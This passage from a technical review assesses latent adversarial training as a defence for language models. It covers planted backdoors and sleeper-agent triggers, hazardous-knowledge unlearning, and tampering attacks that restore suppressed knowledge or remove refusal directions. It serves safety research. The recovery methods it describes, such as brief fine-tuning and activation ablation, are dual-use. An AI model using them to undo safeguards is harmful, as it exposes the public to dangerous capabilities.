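where *y* is the correct answer. With ε = 1 the model predicts half the correct value, and with ε = 3 a tenth of it. As ε grows, the prediction approaches zero whatever the examples contain. An attacker can then hardly change the answer, but the answer is useless. The resulting error is a constant, which the *O*(1) term in the bound absorbs. (In the full theory, training also adjusts the embedding, which could offset some of this shrinkage.) The counterpart in a chat model is one that resists jailbreaks by refusing everything.

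The loss of robustness needs a different explanation. The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, which can fall while the actual error rises. It also describes the exact optimum of a simplified training objective, whereas real fine-tuning runs for a limited number of steps and may not find weights that withstand a very strong adversary, especially one that produces activations no prompt would.

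Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05 in their main experiments on real language models, so those experiments don't test the predicted benefit of a larger budget. The theorem is a reason to expect some perturbation to help, but a developer cannot use it to choose how much.

### Backdoors that LAT removed or strengthened

Backdoors are a demanding test of LAT because the developer does not know the trigger and so cannot include it in training. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors, which they call trojans, in Llama-2-7B by training it to respond to each of eight keywords with a particular nonsense string. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples of desirable text without the trojans, using latent, embedding-space or random perturbations, and measured how unlikely the nonsense strings became after their keywords.

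The experiment used the same eight trojans with two datasets. With Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, LAT removed the trojans better than embedding-space training at every level of ordinary performance. With BeaverTails, another collection of harmless and harmful answers, embedding-space training was better. Which method worked better therefore depended on the dataset.

Some settings and stopping points strengthened the trojans, making the nonsense strings more likely after their keywords. This happened with all three kinds of perturbation, including random ones, so it does not require an adversary in the activations. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could not directly detect this or choose a better stopping point.

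LAT's advantage also varied in the same team's tests on classifiers. The team planted trojans in an image classifier and compared how much LAT and adversarial training on images improved the tradeoff between ordinary accuracy and trojan removal. LAT's improvement was 68% larger when the trigger was a small patch pasted onto the image, but the difference was 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the scene. For a text classifier, the difference was 1.0%.

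Sheshadri and colleagues got much more consistent results with targeted LAT. They used five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on human preferences between answers. Each model gave harmful answers when a particular keyword appeared in the prompt. The team fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), the preference loss described earlier, either alone or with LAT. A separate reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table covers the four backdoors with complete figures.

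| Mean reward | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Backdoor B | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Backdoor C | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Backdoor D | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |

DPO alone left every reward with the trigger below zero, and it strengthened the fifth backdoor. Adding LAT made a large difference in all cases and lowered MMLU by less than one percentage point relative to DPO. But all four models still had rewards between 1.1 and 3.9 points lower with the trigger, which should hardly affect the reward if a backdoor is completely gone. For backdoor D, training with approximate versions of the trigger that a red team had reconstructed raised the reward only to 0.7.

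The two papers' results may differ because of what the developer knew about the backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained on pairs of harmless and harmful answers, and their backdoors produced harmful answers, so their adversary was searching for roughly the right kind of behavior even without the trigger. In the earlier experiment, nothing in the training data resembled the nonsense strings, and nothing directed the untargeted adversary toward them. This explanation remains untested, because the experiments also differed in the number of layers and in how the backdoors were planted. A direct test would run targeted LAT with a target unrelated to the backdoor.

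Sheshadri and colleagues say their results suggest that LAT "is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". The phrase refers to a model that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024 to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could strengthen that backdoor. Sheshadri and colleagues showed that LAT can weaken a backdoor without using its trigger, in cases where preference training alone failed. But they tested different models, and they assumed that the developer has a rough description of the bad behavior. A developer worried about hidden misbehavior may not know whether to look for harmful advice, sabotaged code or something else. The results support LAT as a partial remedy for backdoors whose effects the developer can guess.

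### Model scale

Most of the evidence comes from small models. Casper and colleagues used models with up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and Sheshadri and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion. The 2026 studies in the table used models in the same range. Duddu and He chose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters so that each would fit on one graphics processor together with the model that checks its answers. According to them, *Locket*, a 2026 paper on locking particular features of a language model, used LAT on models with up to 70 billion parameters. This suggests that the method can run at that size, but it does not establish how well such a model would resist jailbreaks in general.

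There appears to be no public disclosure that a leading laboratory has used LAT on a frontier model.

Classifier results from He and colleagues are weak evidence that LAT may work better on larger models. After LAT, GCG succeeded on 14% of film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, 10% with Qwen-2.5-3B and 2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Without LAT, it succeeded on 97% to 99% with all three. But the models come from different developers and differ in much more than size, and each test used only 100 reviews. A better test would apply LAT to several sizes from one model family and tune the settings separately for each.

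Model scale is most likely to cause problems during that tuning. He et al. estimate that the search for perturbations accounts for about two-thirds of LAT's computation when it takes eight steps, and a sweep repeats the training run for every combination of layer and perturbation size. Sheshadri et al. could run such a sweep because each of their LAT runs took less than 12 hours on a single processor. A developer with a much larger model might prefer to copy settings from a small one, but they may not transfer, since the best settings already differed among the three classifiers.

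The measured rates of jailbreaks and refusals may not carry over to larger models either, and could rise or fall. A larger model might separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones more cleanly, which would let it withstand a given perturbation while refusing fewer harmless requests. It might also understand more requests disguised in ciphers or rare languages, which would expose it to attacks that a small model could not follow.

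Latent adversarial training is also harder to apply to agents, which use tools and act over many steps. Besides the user's prompt, an agent reads web pages, files and the results of its own actions, any of which may contain hostile instructions. The agent should often ignore those instructions and continue the task, and teaching it to do so requires different training examples from teaching it to refuse. A series of steps that each look acceptable may also lead to harm, so there may be no single bad answer for the adversary to target.

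## Whether harmful knowledge is removed or only suppressed

When a model fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge after unlearning, the training may have erased the knowledge from the weights (removal) or left it there and stopped the model from using it (suppression). Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes harmful circuitry. Researchers who later altered the weights or activations of LAT-trained models found evidence that mostly points to suppression.

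### Recovery as a test

In a model tampering attack, the attacker tries to restore a suppressed behavior by changing the model's activations or weights instead of its input. Often the attacker only fine-tunes the model a little more. If fine-tuning on ten passages of ordinary biology brings back the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens, the weights must still have held those answers, because the passages cannot have taught them.

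Recovery after fine-tuning on hazardous text is harder to interpret, because the text may teach the model the answers again. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), researchers retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio and tested them on 255 others. WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous biology and cyber knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. None of the well-known unlearning methods tested prevented relearning. But the researchers let training continue to 60% accuracy, and the original model had scored only 51%, so any model that reached 60% must have learned something new. Recovery is better evidence of suppression when the retraining is very brief or the data is unrelated to the hazardous knowledge.

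WMDP accuracy also overstates what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. An unlearned model could therefore rise from 25% to 46% by regaining test-taking habits without regaining any knowledge of biology. A return to the original model's 60% or 70% is much harder to explain this way.

A common way to express recovery is as a share of the accuracy that unlearning took away:

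$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here *A* is accuracy on the hazardous questions. A share near 100% is strong evidence of suppression if the attack could not have taught the answers. A low share is weaker evidence of removal, since a better attack might recover more.

### The original unlearning experiment

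Sheshadri and colleagues tested two methods of unlearning biology and cyber material on Zephyr-7B, which scored 62.5% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, and gradient ascent trains the model to predict that text badly. The researchers ran each method with and without LAT, then briefly retrained every model on only two passages of hazardous text.

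After this retraining, the model with RMU alone scored 50.3% on WMDP-Bio, and the model with RMU and LAT scored 43.0%. Across both methods and both subjects, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT was not used and 59.9% when it was. The researchers call current unlearning methods "surprisingly brittle", and LAT reduced this brittleness but did not eliminate it.

The RMU result is weak evidence by itself. Each figure averages three runs, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the difference of 7.3 points is smaller than its standard error of about 9.4. Both scores are close to the 46% that a model could get by picking the longest answer. But the other three comparisons differ in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation. With gradient ascent, for example, accuracy on the biology questions returned to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it.

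The share of lost accuracy that a model recovers can be lower even when retraining restores just as much knowledge. On the cyber questions, retraining raised the RMU model's accuracy from 28.4% to 35.0% and that of the model with LAT from 24.4% to 31.0%. Both gained 6.6 points, but the share recovered was about 45% without LAT and 35% with it, only because the LAT model started lower. In this case LAT deepened the initial unlearning but did not reduce the gain from retraining.

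In a separate experiment, the team made Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books and then tried to extract the knowledge with prompts. With summaries of the books in the prompt, the familiarity score was 57.5% for the original model, 11.6% after unlearning without LAT, and 3.9% after unlearning with LAT. LAT also lowered the score for questions in Spanish and for jailbreak prompts. LAT therefore made the unlearning hold up against more kinds of input, but these results don't show that the knowledge was removed, because a model that had thoroughly suppressed it would score equally low.

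### A stricter standard of testing

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked unlearned models much harder. They assumed an attacker who can change the weights, intervene in the activations, and use the original model or a close equivalent. They counted unlearning as failed if anyone could recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data with little or no information about the forgotten topic.

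They tested RMU, negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and DPO, which they used to represent ordinary safety training. They did not test LAT, so their results apply to it only by analogy, and as a standard that a claim of removal should meet. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on their version of the WMDP-Bio test.

| WMDP-Bio accuracy, % | RMU | NPO | DPO |
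|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 examples from outside the hazardous topic | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Certain activation directions removed | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| A small set of weights deleted | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Optimized text placed before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered about 92% of the capability lost to RMU. Removing activation directions recovered all of it, and since this attack adds no information to the weights, the knowledge must have been there throughout. RMU was easier to reverse than DPO in every row of the table, although it had seemed stronger than ordinary safety training because it resisted earlier jailbreaks and left little trace of the answers in the residual stream.

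When optimized text restored the RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy, its written answers were still often incorrect and overconfident. This makes the attack less dangerous in practice, but the recovered accuracy still undermines the claim that RMU removed the knowledge.

NPO held up best, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it, though it reduced general ability more. More retraining overcame its resistance too. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a short period of retraining on hazardous text raised the WMDP-Bio accuracy of an NPO version of Zephyr-7B from 26% to 51%, and retraining on more examples raised it to 63%. Adding a new method to NPO kept accuracy at 26% and 36% under the same two attacks, so post-training can slow recovery when the attacker's effort is small.

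### The direct test of LAT

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested RMU with and without LAT on Llama-3-8B, as part of a comparison of eight unlearning methods under 11 attacks, five that change the input and six that tamper with the model. Three of the researchers had also worked on the targeted LAT paper, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result.

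| WMDP-Bio accuracy, % | Original | RMU | RMU with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 70 | 26 | 32 |
| Strongest input attack | 75 | 34 | 39 |
| Strongest tampering attack | 71 | 57 | 64 |
| Share of the gap recovered by tampering | – | 70 | 84 |

RMU lost 44 points of accuracy and regained 31, while RMU with LAT lost 38 and regained 32. LAT did worse on both measures, since the share recovered, calculated with the formula above, was larger and the final accuracy was 7 points higher. In the original experiment, LAT had lowered the final accuracy by about 7 points.

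Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. The original experiment used one weak retraining attack on Zephyr-7B, while Che and colleagues report the most effective of several stronger attacks on Llama-3-8B. LAT may slow the recovery of knowledge under a weak attack without limiting how much a strong attack can recover. The original experiment also averaged three training runs, while Che and colleagues report a single checkpoint for each method.

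The way Che and colleagues chose that checkpoint may matter as well. They saved eight during each training run and reported the one with the highest unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}) - (U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{unlearned}})}{A_{\text{original}} - 0.25}$$

*U* is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. The score is higher when a model loses the hazardous knowledge and keeps everything else, but it does not measure resistance to attack. RMU scored 0.84 and RMU with LAT scored 0.73. A different checkpoint of the LAT model might have resisted tampering better, perhaps with more damage to its other abilities.

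These problems make it unsafe to conclude that LAT weakens RMU. The two tampering gains, 31 and 32 points, are practically equal, and most of the difference in shares comes from the LAT model's higher starting accuracy. But the result is evidence that the knowledge was not removed, because a model that had lost it should not return so easily to 64%, close to the original model's 70%. Every method that preserved general ability failed in a similar way, and a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR kept accuracy low, and it left the model barely fluent.

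One likely reason is that LAT trains against limited changes to the activations, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and can alter the activations at every layer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an alternative in which the adversary perturbs the weights themselves. In outline, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \Big[\max_{\|v\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + v) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big]$$

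where *v* is a change to the weights of length at most ρ, the first loss is high when the model shows the unwanted knowledge, and the second protects its other abilities. This is closer to what a retraining attacker does, but it has not been a reliable fix either. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that it sometimes slightly reduced relearning, with inconsistent gains and frequent losses in ability.

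### Comparison with models that never learned

O'Brien and colleagues provide a second test of LAT and show how models behave when they actually lack the knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about dual-use biology. They then applied circuit breaking, either alone or with LAT, to the models trained on ordinary data. Circuit breaking pushes a model's activations on hazardous text away from their original directions.

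The two versions of circuit breaking performed about equally overall, although the one with LAT tended to resist some input attacks better. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid both, but the filtered models gained no hazardous knowledge from it. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, more than ten times as much as existing post-training methods could. A developer could use a filtered model as a baseline and count an unlearning method as removing knowledge only if its models relearn that knowledge about as slowly.

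Suppression is still useful when the relevant information appears in the prompt. The filtered models could use that information to answer questions, but adding circuit breaking, with or without LAT, made this harder. No defense withstood fine-tuning combined with prompts that contained the information.

No published test from 2026 appears to cover LAT-based unlearning. The closest is *TamperBench* (2026), by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, which covers refusal.

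### Refusal after LAT

Refusal training usually does not aim to remove a model's knowledge, so there is no reason to expect that it does. Tampering tests can still show whether LAT makes refusal harder to remove. Hossain and colleagues applied nine tampering attacks to 21 models, including a LAT model released by its developers. They searched over many settings for each attack and kept only results that preserved most of the model's general ability. After malicious tampering, the LAT model refused about as rarely as the undefended Llama-3-8B, which refused roughly 10% of harmful requests. Che and colleagues also tested LAT-trained refusal and found that every safety-trained model they examined was vulnerable to tampering.

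In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied what LAT does inside Llama-2-7B by comparing the original chat model, a version with embedding-space adversarial training, and a version with LAT at the fourth layer. They measured the difference in activations within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that explain most of the variation.

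| Llama-2-7B, % | Original | Embedding-space training | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the first direction | 49 | 44 | 54 |
| Variation explained by the second direction | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmful requests refused after ablation | 20.4 | 38.1 | 16.9 |

After LAT, two directions explained about three-quarters of the variation, compared with just over half in the original model. The researchers had expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions. Concentrating it in so few could make refusal easier to switch off, and the ablation test in the last row partly supports this. For each model, the researchers computed a single refusal direction from its own activations and removed it while the model responded to 520 harmful requests. Refusal survived much better after embedding-space training than after LAT.

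Abbas and colleagues also conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable than the original, but their data do not establish this because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9% to 23.9% for the original). The LAT model did slightly better than the others against a direction computed from another model, and the direction computed from the LAT model worked best against all three. So LAT seems to have produced a cleaner internal signal for refusal, which an attacker with access to the activations can find and remove.

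The study covers one small model and one kind of ablation. It also used the earlier, untargeted version of LAT, so targeted LAT applied at several layers might organize refusal differently.

### When access to the weights matters

Defenders of LAT can reply that these attacks fall outside its threat model, which covers unforeseen inputs but not changes to a model's internals. RMU was also meant for attackers who can only send prompts. The reply is fair for a closed model whose developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning. People who use such a model through a chat window or API cannot delete an activation direction, so suppression that holds against prompts may be all the developer needs.

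It fails for models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, and for stolen weights. Fine-tuning services are an intermediate case, because the provider can screen the training data and test the resulting model, but Hossain and colleagues point out that attackers can disguise harmful training data to get past the screening. A company could also undo the suppression by accident while adapting an open model to its own documents, as the Wikipedia result suggests.

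The reply also doesn't support the hypothesis about circuitry, because whether the knowledge remains in the weights doesn't depend on who has access. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves used retraining to test their unlearned models.

A model's resistance to tampering may also indicate how well it resists attacks that use only prompts. Across 65 unlearned models, Che and colleagues found that those most vulnerable to input attacks also tended to be the most vulnerable to several kinds of tampering. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the models. It also did at least as well on 60 of them as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team could not see. A developer of a closed model could therefore use fine-tuning to estimate conservatively what an undiscovered jailbreak might extract.

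The evidence for this is less extensive than the count of 65 models suggests, since nearly all of them are successive checkpoints from eight training runs. Among nine models tested for refusal, the researchers found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and ordinary input attacks, although tampering results did correlate with those of a private multi-turn attack. For LAT-trained refusal, a successful tampering attack is weak evidence that a matching jailbreak exists.
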